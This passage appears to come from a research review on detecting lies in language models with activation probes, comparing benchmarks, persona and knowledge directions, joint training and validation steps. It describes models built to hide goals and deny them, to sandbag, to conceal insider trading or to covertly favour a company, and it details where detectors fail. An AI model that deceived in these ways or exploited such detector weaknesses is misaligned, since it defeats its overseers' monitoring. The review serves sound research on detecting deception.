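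On this set, the benchmark's probe for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct had an AUROC of 0.12. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, found the same inversion in a Mistral model, where most probes scored between 0.12 and 0.19. A probe trained on the set's own labels, after a follow-up question, reached at least 0.94. They conclude that the model represents a false denial of hazardous knowledge in the opposite way to a direct fabrication.

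The wording of the replies suggests a simpler explanation. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) found that 125 of Llama's 139 lies deny knowledge, compared with only 135 of its 2,000 honest replies. A probe that gave every denial a low score and ignored everything else would have an AUROC of 0.08, so a probe could be inverted without containing any information about lying.

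Al Zami and colleagues tried to avoid such accidents by using directions that need no labeled lies. Following Mahadik and Skapars (2026), they had the model play deceptive roles, such as a spin doctor, and honest ones, such as a fact checker. A persona direction is the difference between the model's average activations in the deceptive and honest roles. They added ten roles to the published set, including a stonewaller and an amnesiac witness, who both deny what they know.

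They also built a knowledge direction by comparing 60 questions that the model can answer with 60 that nobody can, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. The model's reply to every question is the same inserted denial, so its wording can't contribute to the difference between the two sets.

The table shows the AUROCs in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The benchmark's probe uses layer 20, and the other columns use layer 40, the middle of the model:

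| What the model lies about | Benchmark's probe | Similar probe, layer 40 | Extended persona direction | Knowledge direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| itself, in a game of persuasion | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| facts, on instruction | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| its insider trading | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| the answer to a hazardous question | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| whether it knows such an answer | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
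| mean | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Moving the probe to layer 40 fixed its ranking of lies about knowledge but reversed its ranking of lies about insider trading. The persona direction performed more evenly across the two, but much of its success on lies about knowledge came from the wording. At a strict threshold, a direction built from the ten new roles alone flagged 88% of the lies, 95% of the honest denials and none of the honest claims to know. The new roles' improvement over the published ones was also no larger than adding random roles could produce.

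To remove the effect of wording, the researchers kept only replies that consisted of one identical sentence. They compared each direction with 1,000 random ones. Many random directions did well, because the lies and the honest denials answer different questions, and traces of the question remain in the activations over the reply. The right baseline is therefore well above 0.5. Here it is the AUROC that only 2.5% of random directions exceed:

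| Model | Lies and honest denials | Extended persona direction | Knowledge direction | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 78 and 112 | 0.721 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 494 and 729 | 0.760 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 435 and 128 | 0.518 | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 34 and 85 | 0.624 | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The persona direction did not clearly beat the baseline in any model, although the version using only the published roles did in Mistral (0.784). The knowledge direction beat the baseline in Llama and Mistral, and narrowly in Qwen. It did not in Gemma, where there were few lies and the replies shared only their opening sentence. In Llama, an ordinary probe at the same layer did about as well as the knowledge direction (0.779).

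Al Zami and colleagues do not claim that the direction detects knowledge itself, because the questions behind the lies may resemble the answerable questions used to build it. In a further test on models trained to know a user's gender and deny it, the knowledge direction narrowly beat the random baseline in Llama (0.861 against 0.824) but fell below it in Mistral (0.440 against 0.765). In Gemma, the direction was inverted on instructed lies, with an AUROC of 0.277.

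Even a perfect measure of knowledge could not detect lies by itself, because a model that knows something lies if it denies knowing it but is honest if it claims to know it. Adding a score for denial to a score for knowledge can detect false denials, which have both properties and get the highest total, while honest replies of either kind have only one. Unlike an exclusive-or, this sum works even if the model has never compared the two properties. It fails for false claims to know, which have neither property and would get the lowest total. The researchers' combined detector, the sum of the persona and knowledge directions, was much better than the persona direction on identical denials in Llama, but its mean over the five sets was about the same (0.906 against 0.899).

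How well the persona direction transferred also depended on the model. Al Zami and colleagues compared it with probes trained on one set and tested on the others. The direction transferred better than the probes in Llama, Mistral and Gemma, but worse in Qwen (0.453 against 0.559). Qwen had often failed to stay in character, but changing the prompts so that it stayed in character far more often hardly improved the result.

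They also retested two claims by Ying and colleagues, using 150 role-play questions in ten groups. Pooling all the questions gave a persona direction with a mean AUROC of 0.881, below the 0.911 from the best single group. In Ying and colleagues' test, pooling had matched the best single source. But the tests differ, because these groups contain different questions for the same roles rather than different kinds of lie. Identifying the best group also requires labeled lies. Some of the added questions led honest roles to say truthfully that they didn't know, which made the direction worse at detecting false denials.

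The claim about the covariance-weighted cosine held up better. Its R² for predicting how well each group's direction would work was 0.67, against 0.41 for the ordinary cosine. For transfer between probes trained on different sets, the figures were 0.82 and 0.19. But the plain correlation between a probe's scores and the correct labels did better still, at 0.93. This supports the earlier conclusion that the weighted cosine is mostly another measure of how well a probe agrees with the labels.

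### Few catches at strict cutoffs

An auditor who reads thousands of honest replies for every lie can tolerate few false alarms, so the share of lies caught at a strict cutoff matters more than the AUROC. Suppose the scores for lies and honest replies are normally distributed with equal standard deviations. An AUROC of 0.90 then means the two averages are 1.81 standard deviations apart. A cutoff that flags 1% of honest replies is 2.33 standard deviations above their average, and only 30% of lies score above it. Catching 90% of lies at that cutoff would require a separation of 3.61 standard deviations, or an AUROC of 0.995.

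Al Zami and colleagues chose such a 1% cutoff separately for each set of lies. The extended persona direction caught 47% of the lies in Llama, 43% in Gemma, 14% in Mistral and 2% in Qwen. The ordinary probe at the same layer caught 32%, 28%, 13% and 2%, respectively. None of the six detectors they compared caught half of the lies in any model.

These cutoffs also require known honest replies from each set. The benchmark instead uses a single threshold, which flags 1% of replies to everyday requests. At that threshold, the layer 40 probe caught none of Llama's 139 lies about knowledge, although it separated them from honest replies with an AUROC of 0.94. The shifting mean is again the problem, because the whole set scored below a threshold chosen on everyday requests.

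### Is a lie one variable or several?

The best evidence for a single variable comes from Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*. They trained probes to detect knowing falsehoods, statements that the model believes to be false. Their 163,016 training examples came from 28 sources, and in almost all of them the conversation or common knowledge shows that the reply is false. For instance, a reply may contradict the result of a tool the model just used. The researchers then tested the probes on lies that nobody could recognize without knowing what the model believes.

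In one test, two fine-tuned versions of Qwen3.6-27B both denied having the same hidden goal, but only one had it. The probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. At a threshold from its training data, it flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. This is a stronger control than identical replies to different questions, because both models were denying the same thing. But the two sets of activations came from different models, so some other effect of fine-tuning might have helped the probe separate them.

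Results from another model make that explanation less likely. The model steers enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud company and denies doing so, but behaves normally for free-tier users. The probe flagged 94% of its denials to enterprise customers and only 2% of its denials to free-tier users, although the weights were the same. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal of promoting the company when it deals with free-tier users.

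Some hidden goals were harder to detect. Across eight fine-tuned models, five had AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.997, and the two with a secret about the user's gender had AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.83. The AUROC was only 0.63 for a model trained to underperform in mathematics. The researchers argue that this model didn't believe it had the goal, since the AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the behavior. That may be right, but the low AUROC could also mean that the detector failed, and any missed detection could be explained by saying that the model lacked the relevant belief.

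The probe may also not be detecting the same thing across these lies. It was a small neural network that combined information from six layers and many tokens, so its success doesn't imply a shared linear direction. It also usually worked after a follow-up question, such as whether the model had responded truthfully. The researchers inserted "Yes" and "No" as alternative answers and used the difference between the probe's two scores. Across the eight models, measuring how strongly the model favored the answer that admits a lie did about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908 for the probe.

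The follow-up question may therefore create some of the common variable. Before it, a model that has flattered an expert and one that has hidden a goal may be in quite different states. Afterwards, both have to prepare an answer to the same question. This would help explain why Ying and colleagues' probes failed on sycophantic lies, while Hollinsworth and colleagues detected a similar kind almost perfectly in Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters. In Hollinsworth and colleagues' test, a hint led the model to change its answer, and the follow-up question asked whether it would have given the same answer without help. But a follow-up question doesn't always give different lies a shared representation. When Al Zami and colleagues applied their persona direction at layer 20 of Llama to the "No" after such a question, its AUROC on insider trading fell from 0.99 to 0.17.

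The erasure experiments offer some support for the view that there are several variables, because different kinds of truth shared some directions but not others. Natarajan and colleagues found that different kinds of deception required differently worded training instructions, which is their reason for matching probes to kinds of lie. Moustafa and colleagues trained separate probes on fabrications, exaggerations and omissions, and the best probe depended on the test set and the layer.

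The disagreement comes partly from how a lie is defined. An omission may contain no false statement, and a true statement from a model told to be dishonest is a lie only in that it breaks an expectation. Hollinsworth and colleagues exclude misleading truths from their target, which makes a single variable more plausible from the start. A detector for all forms of deception would have to cover cases that may have a common purpose but don't all involve a false assertion.

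If lies share a variable, a probe trained on all kinds but one should work on the kind left out. Al Zami and colleagues ran this leave-one-task-out test in Llama, with five datasets from Liars' Bench and one of instructed honest and dishonest statements. The mean AUROC was 0.85, compared with 0.73 for probes trained on a single dataset. Without the lies about knowledge, the mean was 0.915.

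## Training a probe on what tasks share

In the toy model, the difference between flagged and unflagged cases in task 1 is g + s₁, where g occurs in every task and s₁ only in task 1. Labels from task 1 can determine this sum, but no number of them can separate g from s₁. That requires information from outside task 1, which researchers have sought in other tasks, in a language model's judgments of which directions seem general, and in role-play that contrasts honest with deceptive characters. Others have stopped looking for g and instead train a separate probe for each kind of lie.

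### Training on many tasks at once

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, collected 49 datasets of correct and incorrect answers, covering 17 kinds of task. They first trained a logistic regression probe only on TruthfulQA. In LLaMA-2-7B-chat, it was 82% accurate on new TruthfulQA examples but 54% accurate on eight other datasets, where guessing would give 50%. They then trained on 41 datasets from 14 kinds of task and tested on the same eight, which belong to the other three kinds: short factual questions, summarization and sentence completion. Accuracy rose to 69% with a logistic regression probe and 70% with a difference-of-means probe.

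Asking the model whether each answer was correct gave 65%. The difference of means beat the better of two output-based methods by 13 percentage points in Mistral-7B, but by only one point in LLaMA-2-13B-chat.

Adding more kinds of task generally raised accuracy, but ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. The toy model predicts this pattern because new tasks average out the task-specific parts, while more examples from the same tasks only make the estimates of those parts more precise.

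*The Confidence Manifold* reports a smaller test with newer models. For each of three datasets (science questions, common-sense questions and claims to verify), it compares a probe trained on TruthfulQA alone with one trained on TruthfulQA and the other two datasets. The table shows average AUROCs over the three targets, along with the average for probes trained on each target itself:

| Model | TruthfulQA only | Three other datasets | The target itself |
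|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| GPT-2-Large | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

Joint training closed most of the gap in Qwen2-7B and less than half of it in Llama-3.2-1B. It hardly helped the GPT-2 models. These are smaller than the others and the only ones without instruction tuning, so either difference could be the reason.

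Part of the gain may come from better training data rather than from training on several tasks. TruthfulQA is an unusual training set because its wrong answers are popular misconceptions. A probe trained on the science questions alone might have transferred to the common-sense questions almost as well as the joint probe. The averages also leave out HaluEval, the dataset on which the TruthfulQA probe gave inverted scores.

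### Known tasks and the next one

Joint training gave similar results in the experiments of Ying and colleagues and in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) when the test examples came from datasets used in training. Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all ten of their sets, and it worked on new examples from the same ten. When Azizian and colleagues trained on all seven of their datasets, the joint probe fell only slightly short of the seventh dataset's own probe. The failure they emphasize came from training on six datasets and testing on the seventh.

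The toy model reproduces both. A joint probe trained on seven tasks has an AUROC of 0.96 on all of them, and a joint probe trained on only six has an AUROC of 0.86 on the seventh.

But a joint probe can succeed on the known tasks even if they have no shared part. Suppose that g is zero and the probe is trained on ten tasks with nothing in common. The average of their specific parts still points partly towards each one, so the probe has an AUROC of 0.81 on each task. If the noise is 0.2 instead of 0.5, this rises to 0.99. On an eleventh task, the AUROC is 0.5 at both noise levels.

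Ying and colleagues' joint probe could have succeeded on sycophantic lies only because training added a direction for sycophancy to the mixture. But they have other evidence that several kinds of truth share directions, since probes trained on one kind transferred to others.

Azizian and colleagues also found that the joint probe did about as well as the sum of the seven separate probes. They take this as evidence that the directions barely overlap, reasoning that overlapping directions would interfere with one another. However, for difference-of-means probes on balanced tasks of equal size, the joint probe is the average of the separate probes, so it has the same direction as their sum whether or not the separate probes overlap. Summing the probes would also strengthen any component they all share, not cancel it.

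The type of probe also affects accuracy. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the difference of means was slightly more accurate than logistic regression on unseen tasks, at 70% compared with 69%. When they added training examples from the test datasets, logistic regression improved to 79% but the difference of means only to 72%. One dataset among 49 hardly changes an average, while logistic regression can adjust its direction to fit that dataset.

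Training an error detector on more tasks still tends to help when the target task is left out of training, but how much it helps probably depends on whether the target resembles the training tasks. The targets in *The Confidence Manifold* were all questions or claims about general knowledge, and the datasets supplied the answers. Azizian and colleagues used answers the model wrote, and their seven datasets included arithmetic.

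### Restricting the probe to a few directions

A probe with thousands of weights can use any difference between its training classes. One remedy is to let it see only a few directions, chosen because they seem likely to carry over. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tried this in Llama-3.1-8B. Their training data were 231 replies from role-play scenarios in which the model had an opportunity to lie. They tested on three other sets:

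- In the first, the model acts as a trader and may conceal insider trading in a report.
- In the second, it has already concealed the trading and has to say whether it took place.
- In the third, it deliberately underperforms on some tasks (sandbagging).

An ordinary probe had AUROCs of 0.71, 0.87 and 0.61 on these sets. The researchers then computed the principal components of the training activations, which are orthogonal directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them, and kept the first 100. Probes trained on the target sets using only these components reached 0.94, 0.95 and 0.87, so the components contained enough information to detect the lies.

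Next, they searched for the components that would make a probe trained on the role-play data work best on each target. Starting from none, they repeatedly added whichever component raised the target AUROC most. The search selected 8 to 15 components, and the resulting probes nearly matched the target-trained ones on the two harder sets, with AUROCs of 0.93 on the insider-trading report and 0.83 on sandbagging. Because the search needs labels from the target, these scores are an upper limit for the method, and the search can't be used on an unseen task.

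Two simpler rules for choosing components failed. Using the components with the largest weights in the role-play probe gave about the same transfer as using all dimensions. Only two of the 15 components this probe relied on most appear in any of the three lists the search produced. Using the components with the largest weights in the target's own probe worked for the insider-trading report but gave an AUROC below 0.5 on sandbagging.

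Large weights are a poor guide because a component that separates lies from honest replies in the training data may separate them in the opposite direction in the target. Let the difference between lies and honest replies along one component be a in the training data and b in the target, both in units of the noise. A probe trained on the training data gives the component a weight of roughly a, so the component adds about a × b to the separation on the target. If a = 2 and b = −2, it subtracts 4, which cancels the contributions of four components with a = b = 1. Choosing components with a large a or a large b doesn't ensure that the two have the same sign, whereas the search tends to keep components where they do.

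This also limits what the successful search shows. Even if two datasets had nothing in common, a and b would have the same sign in about half of the 100 components, and a search with target labels could find them. If there were a common set of deception components, the lists for different targets should overlap. Across the three pairs of lists, five components were shared, compared with about four for random lists of the same lengths, and no component was in all three lists. The two insider-trading lists had none in common, although different sets of components may work equally well for one target.

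To choose components without target labels, Yoo and Skapars gave GPT-5 mini the training examples with the highest and lowest values on each component. The model described the contrast and rated from 1 to 10 how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere. A component that contrasts denying or deflecting with giving details got a 6, the highest rating any component received. One that contrasts talk of medical leave with talk of project status got a 3. Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 components that got a 6 in two separate runs.

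| How the probe's directions were chosen | Insider-trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| all dimensions | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| 19 components rated by GPT-5 mini | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| search with target labels | 0.93 | 0.83 |

The ratings closed 78% of the gap between the ordinary probe and the search on the insider-trading report, and 25% on sandbagging. The 19 components also did better than both the other 81 and the 19 with the most variance. A comparison with random sets of 19 would show more clearly how much the ratings contributed. The judge also missed some useful components, such as the one about medical leave, which the search picked for both targets.

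*The Confidence Manifold* restricts the probe differently, with partial least squares, which finds the directions along which activations vary most closely with the labels. In Qwen2-7B, reducing 3,584 dimensions to five raised the transfer of a TruthfulQA probe from 0.50 to 0.64 on science questions and from 0.47 to 0.61 on common-sense questions. The method finds these directions using only TruthfulQA's labels, so it can't separate g from s₁. The gain more likely comes from less overfitting, since TruthfulQA has fewer examples than the activations have dimensions.

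Restriction can also remove the signal a new task needs, as happened on PopQA when Bhandari and colleagues kept too few directions.

### Acting out the contrast

Examples of real lies are scarce and their labels are uncertain. Training a probe on a contrast that needs no labeled lies avoids both problems, and the contrast can consist of very few examples. For example, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* evaluates a probe built from a single question, "Are you a helpful AI?", answered once with "yes" and once with "no".

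Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, had Llama-3.2-3B play eight deceptive roles and seven honest ones, and asked every role the same ten questions. The questions concern omissions, such as what to include in a project handoff when earlier warnings reflect badly on the speaker. Averaging the activations over each role's replies gave one vector per role. The first principal component of these vectors separated the deceptive roles from the honest ones, and the model's default assistant character lay close to the honest roles.

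The simplest detector scores a reply by its projection on this component, or on the difference between the average deceptive and honest vectors. Both versions worked to some extent on five sets of deceptive replies not used to build them. The second method still uses labeled lies, but trains an ordinary probe only on each activation's projections on the first three components. Because this probe has just three weights and a threshold, it is much less able to learn the peculiarities of one dataset.

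These probes transferred better than probes on full activations between most pairs of datasets, with the largest gains on pairs where full-activation probes transferred poorly. Some did worse on new examples from their own dataset, as one would expect if the three components leave out useful task-specific information.

The same procedure with flattering and blunt roles produced directions for sycophancy. The five sycophancy test sets fell into two groups. Ordinary probes transferred well within each group but poorly between them, and the persona components improved transfer between them. Combining the deceptive and sycophantic roles into one set also helped probes transfer between the two behaviors, mostly where ordinary probes had done badly.

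More roles did not always help, so the result depends on which characters the researcher thinks of. The roles also come with instructions, so the direction may represent playing a part, as it may with instructed lies.

### One probe for each kind of lie

Natarajan and colleagues compared a general probe with specialized ones. Their probes learn to distinguish an honest instruction from a deceptive one, so changing the instructions changes what a probe detects. They wrote pairs of instructions for 16 types of deception, including evasion, concealment and lying under pressure, and 34 pairs that expressed the general contrast between honesty and deception in different ways.

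The best single pair of instructions, chosen using 150 labeled examples from three of the ten test sets, had a mean AUROC of 0.721, compared with 0.689 for the standard instructions. Using the best of the 16 specialized probes for each test set raised the mean to 0.797. On facts that the model knew but misstated under pressure, the probe for lying under pressure had an AUROC of 0.697, compared with 0.374 for the standard probe.

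The larger gain is an upper limit, because the researchers picked each set's probe after seeing how all 16 had performed on it. They ran two further tests to see how much of the gain remains when the probe is chosen beforehand. In the first, the probe that did best on half of a set was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. In the second, they generated new test sets for each of the 16 types of lie. The matching probe beat the standard one in 12 cases but was among the top three in only eight. Knowing the type of lie therefore helps, but less reliably than one would expect from the figure of 0.108.

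The types also overlap. The probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies gave very similar scores, with an average correlation of 0.85. An auditor may therefore need fewer than 16 probes to get the same coverage.

The small gain from a single probe is not evidence against joint training, because the researchers did not train a probe on several types of deception together. The "universal" probe came from one pair of instructions. Their specialized probes still performed far worse than probes trained on each set's own labels. Specialized instructions are most useful when the auditor knows what kind of lie to expect but has no examples of it.

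### Who writes the training text

All these methods also depend on whether the model wrote the probe's training text. Researchers call text the model didn't write off-policy, and Kirch, Dower and colleagues (2026) study its effects in *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation*. Mahadik and Skapars cite this work in arguing that probes learn spurious correlations specific to a dataset.

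Off-policy text is easy to produce and label, but it can add differences unrelated to the model's knowledge or intentions. GPT-4 wrote many of the wrong answers in the datasets of Liu and colleagues. On XSum, a set of news summaries, their logistic regression probe was 64% accurate without any training on summaries. Adding a different summary dataset to the training data raised this only to 66%, but adding examples from XSum raised it to 90%. The probe may have learned to recognize how GPT-4 writes a false summary. Leaving the two summary datasets out of the average reduces the gain from training on the target dataset from 10 points to 6.

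A model also processes an inserted lie as input rather than generating it. Natarajan and colleagues train on inserted statements, whereas Mahadik and Skapars use the model's own replies in every role, which makes the training text more like the text the detector will be used on.

Even when a probe is trained on the model's own text, the lies that are easiest to collect may not be the ones that matter. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports overall AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.98 for a lie detector on two Llama models. More than 90% of the lies in the test followed an instruction to deceive. At the threshold used in practice, the detector flagged only 9% of the uninstructed lies in the smaller model and 2% in the larger one. The paper calls these lies subtle and does not treat the result as strong evidence that the detector is broken. But if a training set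 had the same proportions, learning what distinguishes the uninstructed lies would do little to reduce a probe's training loss.

### Choosing a method

The choice depends on which labels are available and on what one is willing to assume about the shared part:

| What is available | Method | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Labels from many varied tasks | Joint training | The new task contains g, and the specific parts of the old tasks mostly cancel |
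| Labels from one task only | Components chosen by a language model | g lies along components whose meaning is visible in examples |
| Few or no reliable lies | Persona directions | A model playing a deceiver is in a similar state to one that lies unprompted |
| A known kind of lie, without examples | Instructions matched to that kind | The instruction produces the same difference as the real lie; other kinds of lie need not share it |
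| A few labels from the new task | A new probe for that task | The labeled examples are representative; no shared part is needed |

Joint training is the natural starting point for error detection because answer keys exist in many subjects. It is also the best-supported method for unseen tasks. The difference of means is a sensible first probe because it has fewer ways to adapt to the training tasks. Those tasks should differ in as many respects as possible, including format and the source of the wrong answers.

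Few kinds of lies have trustworthy labels, and the kind that matters most may have none. It is therefore reasonable to add persona directions to joint training, since they make a different assumption and may fail in different cases. In the toy model with noise in 100 dimensions, training on as few as ten labeled replies from the new setting works better than training on unlimited data from four other tasks.

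## Testing a detector before relying on it for new tasks

A detector can score well for reasons unrelated to truth, errors or lies, whichever method produced it. The first six steps below check for such reasons. The last two estimate how well the detector will do on an untested task.

### Step 1: Name the target and what must not matter

The definition should state whether a positive case is a false statement, a wrong answer or a lie and, for lies, which belief counts. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* had three models play characters such as a flat-earther, and counted the character's denial that the Earth is a globe as a lie because it contradicts what the same model says as an ordinary assistant. Cooney and colleagues require the model to know that it is lying in the context where it lies, so under their definition a model absorbed in the role may be sincere. A probe that does not flag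 the denial is wrong under the first definition but may be right under the second.

The next step is to list the variables that should not affect the score, such as topic, polarity, length, answer format, instruction, persona and who wrote the text. Two people can check the definition of the target by independently labeling the same sample. If they often disagree, the target is still too vague to test.

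### Step 2: Cross the target with the other variables

In a crossed grid, true and false cases both occur with every combination of the other variables. With two values each for truth, polarity, instruction and persona, and seven tasks, the grid has 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 7 = 112 cells. At fifty examples per cell, the full grid needs 5,600 examples.

*Rift* (2026) shows the problem with not crossing honesty and prompt format. It trained a probe on lies about one subject, such as geography, and tested it on lies about science and history. But every lie followed the same role-play prompt, and every honest answer followed a short, direct question, so a probe that recognized only the role-play prompt would transfer perfectly between subjects. The paper acknowledges this and leaves a test with a second format to future work.

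Some cells of the grid are hard to fill because a model rarely lies when told to be honest. Researchers can insert the missing replies, but then need to check that the insertion doesn't change the scores. They can't assign a model's own errors to cells in advance, so the closest substitute is to sample many answers to each question and compare the right and wrong ones. In either case, a classifier given only the names of the conditions should predict the labels no better than chance. If it does better, the grid is unbalanced.

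### What role-play reveals about eight earlier probes

The 15 characters in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* show how much a test can miss when one of its conditions has no examples. They include a conspiracy theorist, a wizard from the world of Harry Potter and a medieval physician. The researchers collected 1,486 questions on which a character's view conflicts with the facts. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B answered each question once in character and once as a helpful assistant, which gave 8,916 replies.

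In this form, the system prompt (the instructions at the start of a conversation) predicts the label perfectly. Every false reply follows a character prompt and every true one follows the assistant prompt. The researchers therefore made a second version, in which both replies follow the character prompt. They also built three tests that set truth against something that usually goes with it:

- **Likelihood:** earlier rounds of a game reward wrong answers, so the wrong answer becomes the more probable one.
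- **Persona belief:** the prompt describes a character who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, but leaves the model free to disagree.
- **Compliance:** the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choice is between a correct "(13)" and a wrong "[11]". Other examples require round brackets, so the shape of the brackets doesn't reveal the label.

The table shows Llama AUROCs for the eight earlier probes, a version of the first one adapted to chats, and the researchers' own probe.

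| What the probe learned from | Original prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain true and false statements | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| the same statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| honest and dishonest instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| honest and untruthful instructions, no labels | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
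| role-play with a motive to deceive | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| statements, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

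With the original prompts, most of the earlier probes looked usable. When both replies had the same character prompt, two of those usable probes fell below chance. On the compliance test, all but one of the earlier probes ranked the wrong answer in the requested brackets as more truthful. The exception was already inverted on the original replies. These probes seem to have partly learned whether a reply does what the prompt asks, which usually coincides with honesty in their training data. Some of them did much better on the compliance test in the two Gemma models, so what a probe tracks also depends on the model.

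The researchers' own probe is also trained on questions with an order to give the wrong answer, using both the right and wrong answers, labeled by correctness. This cancels compliance much as adding negated statements cancels the part of the true-false difference that reverses under negation. Its perfect scores on the last three tests are weak evidence, because the researchers designed its training data with those confounders in mind. The character results are better evidence, since its training included no characters, but performance was uneven. In Gemma 3, with the same character prompt for both replies, the mean AUROC was 0.90, but the AUROC for the wizard was only 0.69.

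Inserting replies after a prompt that did not produce them can't explain the failures by itself, because the ten probes averaged 0.80 when both replies followed the assistant prompt and 0.68 when both followed the character prompt. Likelihood, persona belief and compliance don't fully explain the failures either. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three tests but 0.17 when both replies followed the character prompt. A list of variables from Step 1 will probably always be incomplete, which is one reason to test on whole new tasks as well.

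### Step 3: Measure decoding, CCGP and PS at every layer

For each layer, the tester reports ordinary decoding accuracy, CCGP and PS for the target, each with the chance level described earlier. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* shows that all three are practical to compute in a language model. Together, they help to locate a failure:

- If ordinary decoding is at chance, either the labels are wrong or the layer has no linear signal to transfer.
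- If decoding is good but CCGP is at chance, the scores for the separate held-out conditions show whether the probe is guessing everywhere or inverted in some of them.
- If PS is high but CCGP is low, the directions agree, and a shifted threshold or noise is the likely problem. The AUROC on the same held-out conditions distinguishes the two.

The choice of layer has to rely on the training tasks alone, preferably on how well the detector transfers between them. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* normally uses the earliest layer with the best score on held-out training data. For the probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions, this rule would have selected layer 4, where the AUROC on the original character replies was 0.65. The AUROC was 0.86 at layer 22, which the researchers chose using a separate set of role-play data.

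### An audit of parallels with neuroscience

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, examined how much such choices matter by retesting four parallels between brains and language models in 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. Only one parallel was consistent across all 17.

One experiment tested steering, which means adding a vector for a concept such as Paris to a model's activations and checking whether the output moves towards that concept. With a standard procedure, larger Qwen3 models seemed easier to steer. But the vector's length ranged from 12% to 27% of the activation's length, depending on the model, so the comparison between models was uneven. The researchers then scaled the vector to the length of the activations and used a separate set of concepts to choose the layer and strength. Steering still worked at every model size, but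 the trend with size was no longer significant, though the data don't rule out a moderate one.

The second was a claim about neurons that respond to numbers. Selecting neurons by their linear correlation with number size found only those whose activity rises or falls steadily as the number increases. In every model, a rule that allowed other response shapes also found neurons that respond most strongly to a middle value.

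The third was a double dissociation, in which disabling "Chinese" neurons mainly harms Chinese and disabling "English" neurons mainly harms English. Both effects were significant in only five of the 17 models, and ranking the neurons differently changed which language looked easier to isolate.

The parallel that held up was a linear map of the world. In every model, a probe could estimate the latitude and longitude of cities left out of its training data, and it failed when the researchers shuffled the labels. Wu and colleagues attribute the positive result to the simplicity of the test, which involves no intervention, no selection of single neurons and no choice of steering strength.

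The audit did not include CCGP or PS. Like the world map, neither requires an intervention, so problems with steering don't apply to them. But picking the best of 80 layers, three tokens and several pairings of conditions can still inflate the score. The researcher has to either repeat the same selection on shuffled data to get a fair chance level or compute the final score on data not used in the selection. In one of Wu and colleagues' models, the most selective neurons separated a concept from other text by about 6 standard deviations, but this dropped to about 2 on new data.

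### Step 4: Leave out one whole task at a time

CCGP tests a detector on new combinations of familiar values, so it doesn't test transfer to a new task, which is a new value. To test that, the tester trains the detector on all tasks but one, tests it on the remaining task, and repeats this for each task. Each time, the tester should choose the layer, the token, any subset of directions and every other setting using only the training tasks. Closely related datasets, such as three sets of trivia questions, should be held out together.

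The drop can be large even with plenty of varied data. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) used 29 datasets to train probes to detect malicious prompts, such as attempts to override a model's instructions. On new examples from the same datasets, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.998. When they left one dataset out of training at a time and tested the probes on it, five kinds of probe had average AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.92.

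When a probe fails on a task left out of its training, comparing it with a probe trained on that task shows what kind of failure occurred. If the second probe does well, the model has a usable signal and the transferred probe has the wrong direction. If the second probe also does badly, changing the training tasks is unlikely to help.

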